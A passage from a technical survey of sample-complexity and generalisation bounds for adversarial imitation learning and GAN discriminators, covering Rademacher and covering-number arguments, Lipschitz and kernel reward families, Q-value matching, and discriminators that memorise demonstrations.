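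Restricting the family to continuous rewards does not help. A reward with a narrow peak of height 1 at each recorded state still averages 1 on the data, while the expert's true expected return falls towards 0 as the peaks narrow. Zhang and colleagues show this for continuous functions between −1 and 1, where the estimation error is 2 almost surely if the true distribution is uniform. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) had already noted that the total variation distance between two samples need not approach the distance between their underlying distributions as the samples grow.

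Training against a very large family of rewards can still be useful when the test family is smaller. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a learner's measured total variation distance is small, its measured gap is also small on every reward that a modest neural network can represent. The estimation error for those rewards can be small, in which case the true gap on them is small too. Such a learner is hard to find, however, because even the expert's own policy does not have a small measured total variation distance.

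### Why smoothness is not enough in high dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014 with an analysis that assumed an unrestricted discriminator and enough samples. Under those assumptions, a generator matches the data distribution if the discriminator cannot distinguish its samples from the data. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked how many samples are enough. Their samples are independent, so each corresponds to one demonstration in a one-step problem.

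"Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)" (2017) defines training as generalising if the distance between a sample of real data and a sample of generated data is close to the distance between the two full distributions. It proves that this can fail for both the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the largest difference between a function's averages on the two distributions, taken over all 1-Lipschitz functions, those whose values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. This condition rules out narrow peaks, but the proof shows that such smoothness isn't enough to prevent memorising.

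The counterexample is a normal distribution in d dimensions in which each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1/d. When d is large, nearly every draw has length close to 1, and two independent draws are nearly perpendicular, so they lie about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The test function is the distance from a point to the nearest recorded sample, which is 1-Lipschitz. It equals 0 on every recorded sample but is above 1.2 for nearly every fresh draw, so the Wasserstein distance between the distribution and the recorded samples is at least 1.1. Capping the function at 1 turns it into a reward between 0 and 1 whose estimation error is also close to 1.

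More samples help only when there are exponentially many of them. The probability that a fresh draw lies within 1.2 of some recorded sample is at most m times a quantity that shrinks exponentially with d. At d = 1,000, the chance for a single recorded sample is below one in ten billion, so even a million samples leave the total below one in 10,000. (The printed proof allows the recorded samples to be arbitrary points. It needs typical samples, because a recorded point at the centre would be only about 1 away from fresh draws.)

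Arora and colleagues draw two conclusions, which correspond to the rows of the table above. If the generator is perfect, a sample of its output and a sample of real data are still more than 1 apart in Wasserstein distance. If the generator has memorised the training data, the measured distance is close to 0 while the true distance exceeds 1. Blurring both samples with noise whose typical length is below a small constant divided by √(log m) still leaves the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them above log 2 − 1/m with high probability.

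These results were consistent with the successful experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues with "Wasserstein GANs". Arora and colleagues observe that those experiments used a neural network in place of the full set of Lipschitz functions, and so minimised a different distance from the Wasserstein distance.

### Limiting the network

Arora and colleagues call this different distance the neural net distance. It is the R-distance for the family of all functions that a given architecture with p parameters can represent. Their Theorem 3.1 states that the measured distance is within ε of the true distance, with probability at least 1 − exp(−p), if both samples contain at least

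m ≥ c · pΔ² · log(L·L_φ·p/ε)/ε²

points. Here L limits how fast the network's output changes as its parameters change. The training objective may apply a further function φ to the output, such as a bounded version of the logarithm. The values of φ lie between −Δ and Δ, and L_φ limits how fast they change. The constant c is unspecified. The dimension d of the data does not appear.

The proof uses a covering number to reduce the infinite family to a finite one:

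1. Choose a finite set of parameter vectors such that every allowed vector lies within ε/(8L·L_φ) of one in the set. The logarithm of the number of vectors needed is at most a constant times p·log(L·L_φ·p/ε).
2. For one network in the set, the probability that its average over the data is off by more than ε/4 is at most 2·exp(−ε²m/(2Δ²)). The stated m is large enough for a union bound over the whole set.
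3. Move from any other network to its nearest neighbour in the set. This changes the true average by at most ε/8 and the average over the data by at most ε/8, so the error is at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2.
4. Apply the same argument to the generator's samples, which adds another ε/2.

This is the same union bound as in the linear theorems, except that the logarithm of the covering number replaces the logarithm of the feature count. The amount of data needed therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. As with the two-term inequality, the same real samples can be used for every generator that appears during training.

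For the HalfCheetah discriminator, with p = 12,601, the covering argument shows that about 51 million demonstrations are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. For 64 linear features, the same accuracy took about 1,600. The calculation assumes that the discriminator's parameter vectors have length at most 1, that L = 1 and that outputs lie between 0 and 1. A spacing of 0.0125 then requires at most 161^p networks. The natural logarithm of that number is about 64,000, and Hoeffding's inequality converts this into the number of demonstrations. Because the bound gives only a sufficient number and covers every network of this size, it is consistent with Ho and Ermon's result with four trajectories, but it does not explain that result.

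Counting parameters causes part of the excess. A linear reward with k weights has k parameters, yet the number of demonstrations grows only with log k when the absolute weights add up to at most 1. Limiting the weights of deep networks can help in the same way. Zhang and colleagues give a bound that depends on norms of the weight matrices and only logarithmically on network width. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) proves upper and lower bounds that agree in their dependence on the sample size and on these norms, so no other estimator can improve on plain averages by more than a constant factor in that dependence.

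Such limits also matter in training. In *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2019) traced training failures to discriminators that generalise poorly.

### What a limited discriminator misses

The bound on the neural net distance also shows how a generator can fool a discriminator by memorizing images. If every network with p parameters has nearly the same average output on a sample as on the full distribution, no such network can distinguish the two. A generator that stores about p/ε² real images, up to logarithmic factors, and outputs one at random is therefore within ε of the true distribution in neural net distance, even if that distribution contains exponentially many kinds of image. Giving the discriminator more real samples does not help, because the limit is its capacity.

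The replay learner from the table above has a true worst gap of 1 over all rewards between 0 and 1, however many recordings it has, but its gap over the rewards that a p-parameter network can represent falls below ε once there are enough recordings. Such replay is a failure for someone who wants the full distribution of images, and Arora and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment that found a lack of diversity in trained GANs. However, a uniform guarantee over the network's rewards only bounds the gap on those rewards, so it permits a learner that repeats a limited set of behaviours unless some reward in the family measures variety.

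Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between discrimination and generalisation. They call a family of functions discriminative if any two distributions with equal averages on every function in it must be identical. Some surprisingly small families are discriminative. Equal averages on the members imply equal averages on their weighted sums, so a family is discriminative if its weighted sums can approximate every bounded continuous function. Single neurons meet this condition because a weighted sum of them is a network with one hidden layer, which can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region.

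The family of single neurons also needs little data. For neurons that output max(v·x + b, 0), where x lies in the unit ball and (v, b) has length 1, Zhang and colleagues bound the error with m samples by (4√2 + 4√(log(1/δ)))/√m, excluding optimisation error and error due to the generator's limits. At δ = 0.05, about 16,000 samples bring the bound below 0.1 in any number of dimensions.

However, the gap on other rewards may be large even when the gap on every neuron is small. If a reward is approximated by a weighted sum of neurons, its gap is at most the R-distance times the sum of the absolute weights, plus twice the approximation error, as in the linear case. Better approximations usually need larger weights, which increase the first term. For general bounded Lipschitz rewards in d dimensions, Zhang and colleagues obtain a gap of order D^(2/(d+3)), up to logarithms, where D is the worst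 gap on single neurons. If D = 0.01, this is 0.1 in one dimension but 0.7 in the 23 dimensions of HalfCheetah, ignoring constants. By their bound, reaching D = 0.01 takes about 1.6 million samples.

Larger networks reduce the weights needed to express a given reward, which makes a small R-distance more informative, but they also increase the estimation error. The number of samples a bound requires depends on the analysis behind it. For networks with p parameters, the number grows with p²L² in Zhang and colleagues' bound, but with p and only the logarithm of L in Arora and colleagues' bound. Zhang and colleagues also let each parameter range from −1 to 1, while Arora and colleagues keep the whole parameter vector within length 1.

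A discriminator that is too weak may also explain why, in GAN experiments, the likelihood of held-out data under the trained generator sometimes fell as the training loss improved. Likelihood depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the real and generated densities. A small neural net distance controls likelihood only if weighted sums of discriminators can express that logarithm with moderate weights, and for images the ratio may not exist.

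### Lipschitz rewards and kernel rewards

A designer can limit the family by smoothness instead of specifying a network. In a driving task, a Lipschitz limit gives nearly identical situations nearly identical rewards. Sriperumbudur and colleagues bound the estimation error for this family when the data lie in a bounded convex region. With m samples, the bound shrinks as m^(−1/2) in one dimension, with an extra factor of log m in two, and as m^(−1/d) when the dimension d is more than two. In those higher dimensions, halving the bound takes 2^d times as many samples, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

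The function "distance to the nearest recorded sample" again shows why. Suppose samples are uniform on a cube with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The chance that a given sample lies within 0.1 of a new point is at most 0.2^d, or about one in ten million for d = 10. The average distance from a new point to the nearest of m samples has a lower bound slightly below half of m^(−1/d). Since the function is 0 at every recorded sample, the expected estimation error is at least this average distance.

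| Dimensions d | Lipschitz rewards: samples needed, at least | Kernel rewards: samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 5.9 million | 100 |
| 23 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 100 |

Both columns are for an expected estimation error of 0.1. Using a better estimator than the raw sample would not change the values much. According to *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (2018), the sample typically achieves the best possible rate when nothing more is known about the distribution.

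Real recordings may require fewer samples than a uniform distribution on a cube. A running robot's joints move together, so its 23 coordinates may stay close to a set with far fewer dimensions. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that the rate for a single distribution can change radically as the sample grows. The steps of one trajectory also depend on one another, unlike the samples in the table. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (2013) extends its bounds to Markov chains, but bounds for imitation itself did not appear until 2019.

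Kernel rewards avoid the dependence on dimension. A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two points. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel reward is a weighted sum a₁k(x, x₁) + a₂k(x, x₂) + …, or a limit of such sums. Its squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j, and the family contains all rewards with norm at most 1. If the points xᵢ are far apart, the squared weights add up to at most 1. The family is therefore an infinite-dimensional version of the one in Abbeel and Ng's proof, in which the R-distance is a Euclidean distance.

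If k(x, x) = 1 everywhere, the expected squared error of the average over m samples is at most 1/m, as with the 64 grid regions. The expected estimation error is therefore at most 1/√m in any dimension, which gives the 100 samples in the table. The worst reward also has an explicit formula, so computing the distance between two samples takes little compute. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes this advantage in its review of such measures.

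This family still contains the memorising test, but the limit on the norm keeps its values small. The test has a narrow bump at each of the m recorded points. The squared weights can sum to at most 1, so each bump can be only 1/√m high. The reward then averages 1/√m over the data and almost 0 on fresh points, so the upper limit on the error is nearly exact.

The same limit applies to rewards that someone might care about. A reward that is 1 near any of 100 widely separated targets and 0 elsewhere has norm 10. To guarantee a gap of ε for this reward, the learner needs an R-distance of ε/10 on the kernel family, which takes 100 times as many demonstrations as a reward of norm 1. In high dimensions, a reward that is high throughout a large region may need an enormous number of narrow bumps. Wider bumps reduce that number but cannot represent sharp differences between nearby states.

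## Covering-number and Rademacher bounds for imitation learning, 2019 to 2021

Between 2019 and 2021, several papers adapted the GAN bounds to imitation learning, where steps within a demonstration depend on one another and a user wants to limit the value gap on a reward that may lie outside the discriminator's class. The GAN bounds assume independent samples and limit a distance between distributions. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) and the paper by Chen and colleagues both start by bounding the estimation error with Rademacher complexity.

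### Bounding the estimation error

Let z₁, …, zₘ be m independent demonstrations, and let r(z) be the return of demonstration z under reward r, on the 0-to-1 scale. Let Φ be the maximum of J(E; r) − Ĵ(E; r) over the reward family, which is the most that the demonstrations understate the expert's return. The two-term inequality only requires an upper bound on Φ.

Replacing one demonstration changes every average by at most 1/m, so it changes Φ by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any function with this bounded-differences property. With probability at least 1 − δ,

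Φ ≤ E[Φ] + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

At δ = 0.05 and m = 10,000, the second term is 0.012 for every family. The size of the family affects only E[Φ].

The next step, symmetrisation, bounds E[Φ]. Imagine a second set of demonstrations z′₁, …, z′ₘ, which nobody has to record. The expert's true expected return is the expected average over this second set, so

E[Φ] ≤ E[max over r of (1/m) Σ (r(z′ᵢ) − r(zᵢ))].

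Because zᵢ and z′ᵢ have the same distribution, swapping them does not change the expectation, so neither does multiplying each difference by a random sign. Maximising separately over the z′ terms and the z terms cannot decrease the result, and each maximum has an expected value equal to the Rademacher complexity, Rad, so E[Φ] ≤ 2·Rad.

This step can make the bound much looser. A family that contains only the constants 1 and −1 has no estimation error, because all the differences r(z′ᵢ) − r(zᵢ) are zero. But taking the maxima separately loses this cancellation, and the family's complexity with 100 demonstrations is about 0.08.

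Rad is an average over the unknown distribution of demonstrations. The empirical Rademacher complexity, Rad(z), keeps the recorded demonstrations fixed and averages only over the random signs. Replacing one demonstration changes Rad(z) by at most 1/m, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again. If each use of it may fail with probability δ/2, the result is

Φ ≤ 2·Rad(z) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

The right-hand side depends only on the family, the recorded demonstrations and δ. The same bound limits how far the demonstrations overstate the expert's performance, because negating every reward does not change the family's complexity.

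### Weight norms and parameter counts

For a family of N rewards between 0 and 1, Massart's lemma gives Rad(z) ≤ √(ln N/(2m)). This bound holds for every set of demonstrations, so the third step is unnecessary. For 1,000 rewards, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the Rademacher argument requires about 9,800 demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound requires only about 2,000, so Rademacher complexity doesn't help with a finite family of this size.

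It is more useful for infinite families with limited weights. Suppose each demonstration has a vector of feature averages φ(z) with length at most 1, and the reward is w·φ(z) for some weight vector w of length at most W. For fixed signs, the best w points in the direction of the signed sum of the vectors φ(zᵢ), and the maximum is W/m times the length of that sum. The signs are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and the expected squared length is at most m. Therefore

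Rad(z) ≤ W/√m,

and the number of features does not appear. If instead the absolute weights add up to at most 1 and each feature lies between 0 and 1, the best w puts all its weight on a single feature. The family then behaves like 2k functions, and the logarithm in Syed and Schapire's bound returns.

With W = 1, the norm bound guarantees an error of 0.05 with about 7,900 demonstrations, whether there are three features or 512. The covering argument that Arora and colleagues used for networks gives 8.3 million for 512 weights. It gives the smaller number when there are few weights and they can be large. With three features, W = 100, and rewards clipped to [0, 1], the norm bound requires about 16 million demonstrations, while the covering argument requires about 26,000 because its requirement grows only logarithmically with W.

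The same holds for a network with one hidden layer in a one-step problem. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, each hidden unit's weight vector has length at most V, and the absolute output weights add up to at most A. For any fixed choice of the random signs, the best network puts all its output weight on the single hidden unit that fits the signs best. The Rademacher complexity of this class of networks is therefore at most 2AV/√m, regardless of the number of hidden units.

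For deeper networks, Xu and colleagues use a bound based on two limits on each layer's weights. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer's matrix can stretch a vector, is at most b_s. The lengths of the units' weight vectors add up to at most b_n. With L layers, the complexity term grows as L^(3/2)·b_s^(L−1)·b_n. Doubling b_s in a three-layer network multiplies this term by four, even with the same number of parameters. Width can still matter, because the sum limited by b_n usually grows with the number of units.

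### Steps that depend on one another

In the linear theorems, a trajectory of any length supplies one observation per feature. Chen and colleagues instead define return as the long-run average reward per step, so a long trajectory can supply more than one. Their data are n trajectories of T steps each, with rewards between −B and B.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a learner whose measured R-distance is within ε of the smallest that any policy attains. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true R-distance exceeds the smallest attainable one by at most ε plus a constant times

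B·√(log N/(nT/ζ)) + B·√(log(1/δ)/(nT/ζ)).

Here N is the covering number of the reward family at error √(ζ/(nT)), and ζ measures how long the expert's behaviour takes to become nearly independent of its past.

To define ζ, Chen and colleagues assume that the expert's states and actions are exponentially β-mixing. The coefficient β(k) measures how much knowing everything up to a given step can change the probabilities of events at least k steps later, and it must satisfy β(k) ≤ β₀·exp(−β₁k^α) for positive constants β₀, β₁ and α. For example, knowing a car's lane now helps predict its lane a second later, but hardly helps predict it ten minutes later. They also assume that the trajectory is stationary, meaning that it starts from the expert's long-run distribution over states.

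The proof cuts a trajectory into 2m blocks of b steps and treats the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately. Any two neighbouring odd-numbered blocks have b steps between them, so they are almost independent. By a lemma of Bin Yu from 1994, replacing the m odd-numbered blocks with truly independent ones changes the probability of any event by at most (m − 1)β(b). The three steps of the Rademacher argument then apply, with blocks in place of demonstrations. Longer blocks reduce the dependence but also leave fewer of them. Chen and colleagues choose

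b = (log(4β₀T/δ)/β₁)^(1/α),

which matches ζ except for the 4 inside the logarithm.

Suppose β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0.1, α = 1 and δ = 0.05. For a 1,000-step trajectory, the block length b is about 113, which gives about four odd-numbered blocks. A 100,000-step trajectory gives about 310. The effective sample size is therefore proportional to T/ζ for one trajectory and to nT/ζ for n trajectories.

The last step uses Dudley's entropy integral to bound the Rademacher complexity by a covering number. This method approximates each reward through a chain of increasingly fine steps and adds up the errors along the chain. The resulting bound is the square root of log N divided by the number of blocks.

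The mixing assumption excludes some ordinary tasks. If the expert chooses one of two routes at the start and never leaves it, the first step determines the route at every later step, so β(k) does not fall to zero. A single trajectory then shows only one route, however long it lasts. The formula also undervalues short trajectories. It counts a trajectory with T below ζ as less than one observation, although n separate trajectories supply at least n independent observations. To handle several trajectories, Chen and colleagues join them end to end and assert that the joined sequence is still mixing. The logarithm in ζ should then contain nT instead of T, which changes the numbers only slightly.

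Their two corollaries insert particular covering numbers. Corollary 1 covers rewards that are weighted sums of q features, with a limit on the length of the weight vector, and the main term of the bound is proportional to √(q·log(nT/ζ)/(nT/ζ)) up to constants. Corollary 2 covers networks with D layers of width d and spectral norms of at most 1. Its main term is

√(d²D·log(D·√(d·nT/ζ))/(nT/ζ)).

The product d²D is roughly the number of weights, so the bounds in both corollaries depend on the number of parameters. The linear family doesn't need this dependence, because the proof uses the empirical Rademacher complexity, which is bounded directly by W/√m, without q.

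Chen and colleagues compared these two kinds of reward in experiments on three control tasks. One was a network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. The other had the same structure but kept both hidden layers at their random starting values, so training changed only the last layer's 512 weights. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 observation and 3 action variables, the full network had about 539,000 trainable weights, not counting biases. It scored slightly better than the restricted network, but its training was slower and less stable. Both networks had 500 expert trajectories. Chen and colleagues did not vary that number, so the experiment does not show how the generalisation error depends on it.

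### From the discriminator class to the true reward

A small R-distance gives a guarantee for a user's reward only if that reward is related to the discriminator class. Xu and colleagues state this relation explicitly.

Their samples are independent state-action pairs from the expert's discounted distribution. A user could obtain them by taking one pair from each demonstration, choosing step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. With m pairs from the expert, m from the learner and discriminators between −Δ and Δ, their Lemma 2 bounds the R-distance by the sum of

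- the smallest measured distance that any available policy attains,
- the error left by imperfect training,
- 2·Rad(expert's pairs) + 2·Rad(learner's pairs) + 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m).

The bound contains two complexities because both the expert's and the learner's averages are estimated from samples. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, reducing the square-root term alone to 0.1 takes 53,000 pairs. Even if the learner can choose the expert's own policy, the smallest measured distance is usually above zero because two samples from the same policy differ. The proof assumes that the learner's policy is fixed before its m samples are drawn. If training used those samples to choose the policy, the user needs either fresh samples from the final policy or a union bound over all the policies considered.

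Theorem 2 turns this into a bound on the value gap. It assumes that the true reward r lies in the linear span of the discriminator class, so that

r = c₀ + c₁D₁ + … + cₙDₙ

for some discriminators Dᵢ and numbers cᵢ. The constant c₀ adds the same amount to both returns and cancels. The gap on each Dᵢ is at most the R-distance if the class is symmetric. Adding up the terms gives

value gap ≤ (|c₁| + … + |cₙ|)·(R-distance)/(1 − γ).

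Xu and colleagues call the smallest possible sum of the |cᵢ| the compatible coefficient. They do not assume symmetry, but the inequality requires it whenever some cᵢ is negative.

Suppose the discriminator class contains all 1-Lipschitz functions of x, where x is the following distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. A reward that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0.4 and x = 0.5 has a slope of 10, while no discriminator has a slope above 1, so the reward's compatible coefficient is 10. If the estimation error falls as 1/√m, this reward needs 100 times as many demonstrations as a reward with coefficient 1, as does the kernel reward of norm 10.

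If the reward lies outside the span, no coefficient exists and the theorem gives no guarantee. Xu and colleagues give the extreme case of a class of constant functions. Every sample average is then exact and the R-distance is zero for every learner, so the class generalises perfectly with a single demonstration. However, its span contains only constant rewards, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any reward under which policies differ in return.

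Xu and colleagues used a gradient penalty, which penalises the discriminator whenever its slope differs from 1, to test the trade-off between a small coefficient and a small estimation error. On three simulated locomotion tasks, penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 worked better than 0 or 10. Reducing the number of layers had no clear effect. The results fit the theory, but the penalty also changes how training proceeds, so the experiment does not separate its effect on generalisation from its effect on optimisation.

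### Learning without the expert's actions

Choosing the class becomes harder when the demonstrations omit the expert's actions, as in a video of someone performing a task. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) analysed this problem for tasks with H steps, K possible actions and a cost of at most 1 that depends on the last observation.

The algorithm learns a separate policy for each step, in order. At step h, it runs the policies learned so far, takes a random action and records the next observation. It weights each record by K times the probability that a candidate policy would have taken that action, so it can evaluate every candidate on the same data. It then chooses the policy whose next observations are hardest for discriminators in a class F to tell from the expert's.

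For finite classes, Sun and colleagues use a number of expert observations and learner records at each step proportional to

K·log(|Π||F|H/δ)/ε²,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and |F| the number of discriminators per step. The learner's expected cost then exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε + H²ε_B, where ε_B is an error explained below. For a fixed gap, ε must shrink as 1/H², so the number of demonstrations in the theorem grows as H⁴.

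The bound depends on K and |Π| because of the learner's data. Averages over that data must be accurate for every candidate policy at once, and weights of up to K make them noisier. The expert's averages need only about log(|F|H/δ)/ε² demonstrations, by the argument behind the two-term inequality. Sun and colleagues use the larger number for both the learner's data and the demonstrations, so a user who finds demonstrations expensive could record fewer than the theorem states.

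The other error, ε_B, is the inherent Bellman error. When the expert acts at step h, the expected value of each discriminator at step h + 1 is a function of the observation at step h, and ε_B measures how far the discriminator class at step h is from containing these functions. Suppose the discriminators at step 5 measure only a car's speed, while those at step 6 also detect whether the car has stopped. The learner may reach step 5 with the right speed but an empty tank, and then no action will match the expert at step 6. To detect this problem, the step-5 class needs a function of the fuel level. More demonstrations do not reduce ε_B, and enlarging every class does not always help, because each function added at one step gives the class at the previous step another function to represent.

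Using all bounded functions would remove ε_B, but Sun and colleagues prove that memorisation then makes the learner fail, as it does with GANs. Even with two candidate policies, one of them the expert's, samples from both can look equally different from the expert's sample.

Smoothness gives an intermediate case. If the dynamics and the expert's policy change gradually with the observation, suitable Lipschitz discriminators have ε_B = 0. The number of demonstrations then grows as 1/ε^(d+2), where d is the covering dimension, which can be smaller than the number of variables in an observation. When d = 3, halving ε multiplies the number by 32, whereas the bound of Sriperumbudur and colleagues for the same kind of family implies a factor of 8. The difference arises because the proof covers the family at a single error level, and a chain of approximations would give a tighter bound.

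Access to the expert during training also removes ε_B from the bound. The learner reaches an observation, asks the expert to act for one step, and records what happens next. The excess cost is then at most Hε for any finite class that contains the expert's value functions.

### Testing rewards or value functions

Sun and colleagues' discriminators have to represent value functions (expected future costs) as well as immediate costs. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) compared matching the expert on rewards with matching it on Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it in a given state and following some policy afterwards.

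To match rewards, the learner must run its own policy and see which states it reaches. To match Q-values, it can stay on the recorded trajectories. The performance difference lemma makes this possible by writing the value gap as

J(E; r) − J(L; r) = E over expert trajectories of Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − average of Q(sₜ, a) over the learner's actions],

where Q belongs to the learner's policy. Every state in this sum comes from the expert, so the learner needs neither the environment nor further help. A third option uses the expert's Q-values in states that the learner visits, which requires both the environment and an expert who answers questions.

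For an error of ε per step in the matching game, after scaling the test functions to the same range, Swamy and colleagues obtain these limits on the undiscounted value gap over H steps, up to constants:

| Quantity matched | Learner needs | Upper bound | Worst case at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Environment | εH | εH |
| Learner's Q-values | Recordings only | εH² | εH² |
| Expert's Q-values | Environment and a live expert | εCH | εH |

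C is the recoverability constant, the largest amount by which any action's Q-value can differ from the average Q-value of the expert's actions. If the expert can undo any mistake in about ten steps, C is about 10 even when H is 1,000.

In a task with H steps, a wrong first action may send the agent over a cliff permanently. If the learner makes this mistake with probability p, it also loses reward in every later step, so the average error in its rewards is about p per step. On the expert's trajectories, the mistake appears only in the first step and adds just p/H to the average error. A learner with an average error of ε on those trajectories may therefore fall with probability εH. Each fall loses about H in total reward, so the expected loss can reach about εH².

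The ε in this table includes both optimisation and estimation error, so the bounds do not directly give a number of demonstrations. If estimation is the only error and falls as 1/√m, matching Q-values takes H² times as many demonstrations for the same gap. It also needs a larger class of test functions, because the class must contain the Q-values of every policy the learner might choose, under every reward. Three rewards and a million policies can produce three million Q-functions, which raises the log-cardinality from 1.1 to 14.9.

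Behaviour cloning also uses only the recorded trajectories. Xu and colleagues prove a similar contrast for discounted returns, with a bound that grows as 1/(1 − γ)² for behaviour cloning and as 1/(1 − γ) for adversarial imitation. They also compared the methods using three expert trajectories per task, and the table shows each learner's return as a percentage of the expert's.

| Task | Method | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
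|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Behaviour cloning | 99 | 56 | 18 |
| | Adversarial | 95 | 95 | 98 |
| Walker2d | Behaviour cloning | 105 | 71 | 32 |
| | Adversarial | 99 | 98 | 92 |
| HalfCheetah | Behaviour cloning | 38 | 27 | 13 |
| | Adversarial | 18 | 49 | 81 |

The adversarial learner also collected three million samples from the environment, while behaviour cloning had none.

A bound that grows more slowly with the horizon can still require more demonstrations. For a deterministic expert in a known class of policies, Xu and colleagues' bound for behaviour cloning falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m, where m is the number of samples. With γ = 0.99, e¹⁰⁰ candidate policies, 95% confidence and rewards between −1 and 1, it requires about 206,000 samples for a gap of 0.1 and 2.1 million for a gap of 0.01. The square-root term alone in the adversarial bound requires 53,000 and 5.3 million, even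 with a compatible coefficient of 1. The guarantee for adversarial imitation can therefore require fewer samples at a gap of 0.1, but the one for behaviour cloning requires fewer at 0.01.

### Choosing the size of the class

The span condition can hold approximately. If a combination of discriminators matches the test reward to within η at every step, the bound grows by 2η on the 0-to-1 scale, as it did for sums of neurons.

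A passenger might prefer some following distance c*, so that the test reward at distance x is 1 − |x − c*|, with x between 0 and 1. The designer divides this range into k equal intervals and uses all rewards between 0 and 1 that are constant on each interval. Doubling k from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on gives nested classes, starting with the constant functions.

Within an interval of width 1/k, the passenger's reward changes by at most 1/k, so a constant can approximate it to within 1/(2k). The uncovered part of the reward therefore adds at most 1/k to the value gap. The estimation error is the total variation distance between the expert's true and recorded shares of time in the k intervals, and its expected value is at most ½√((k − 1)/m). Sun and colleagues give the same square-root growth for discriminators that are constant on groups of similar states. If the expert's policy is available and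 training is exact, the estimation error counts twice, and the expected value gap is at most

√((k − 1)/m) + 1/k.

| Intervals k | Uncovered reward | Estimation, m = 400 | Total, m = 400 | Estimation, m = 10,000 | Total, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
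| 64 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The best k is close to the cube root of 4m, where m is the number of demonstrations. This is about 12 for 400 demonstrations and 34 for 10,000. With k chosen this way, halving the bound requires eight times as many demonstrations.

The class of 1-Lipschitz rewards includes every passenger's preference and needs far fewer demonstrations than the interval classes. In one dimension, its expected estimation error with m demonstrations is at most 1/(2√m), and the bound on the value gap is 0.05 with 400 demonstrations and 0.01 with 10,000. The interval classes need more data because they include rewards that jump at every boundary, and the learner has to match the expert on those rewards even though no passenger has such preferences.

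## How overly powerful discriminators fail in training, 2018 to 2026

In the bounds so far, the only effect of a larger discriminator class is a larger estimation error. In training, a powerful discriminator causes two further problems that have little to do with sampling. Papers often describe all three problems as overfitting, but more demonstrations reliably reduce only the estimation error.

A discriminator memorises when it distinguishes the training demonstrations from new behaviour by the same expert. More demonstrations reduce this error, at a rate that depends on the class of discriminators. A user can detect memorisation by keeping some demonstrations out of training and comparing the discriminator's outputs on those with its outputs on the training demonstrations.

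A discriminator can also separate the expert from the learner so sharply that its output no longer helps the learner improve. Let D be the probability that a state comes from the expert (the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention), and let the reward be −log(1 − D). Suppose the expert keeps 30 metres from the car in front, while the learner keeps 10 metres and tries out 12. A gradual discriminator might output 0.12 at 10 metres and 0.17 at 12, which gives rewards of 0.13 and 0.19, so the learner earns more at 12. If the discriminator is ten times as steep, both outputs are below one in a million and both rewards are almost zero. More demonstrations would not help, because the expert and the learner do behave differently and the steep discriminator correctly classifies both distances as the learner's. A different reward formula might help. With log D − log(1 − D), the steep discriminator gives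 rewards of −20 at 10 metres and −16 at 12, so the learner again earns more at 12.

Finally, the discriminator may rely on a real difference that has nothing to do with the task. If every recording shows a robot with a light gripper and the learner's robot has a dark one, the discriminator can separate them by colour alone, and more recordings of the same light gripper wouldn't help. If the family contains a reward for gripper colour, the value gap on that reward is real, not an error under a uniform guarantee, and no policy can close it, so the designer has to remove that reward from the family.

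### Memorised block positions and a repainted gripper

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. Each episode scored one point for every step in which the task was complete, up to 200 points. One task was to lift a red block, and a harder version added two other blocks that the robot could ignore.

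With the extra blocks present, the standard discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorising the 100 starting layouts. Its outputs approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on 25 held-out ones, so it classified new human demonstrations as the learner's. When Żołna and colleagues started the learner's training episodes from the recorded layouts, the discriminator could no longer use the layouts to distinguish the learner's episodes from the demonstrations, and the same method did much better.

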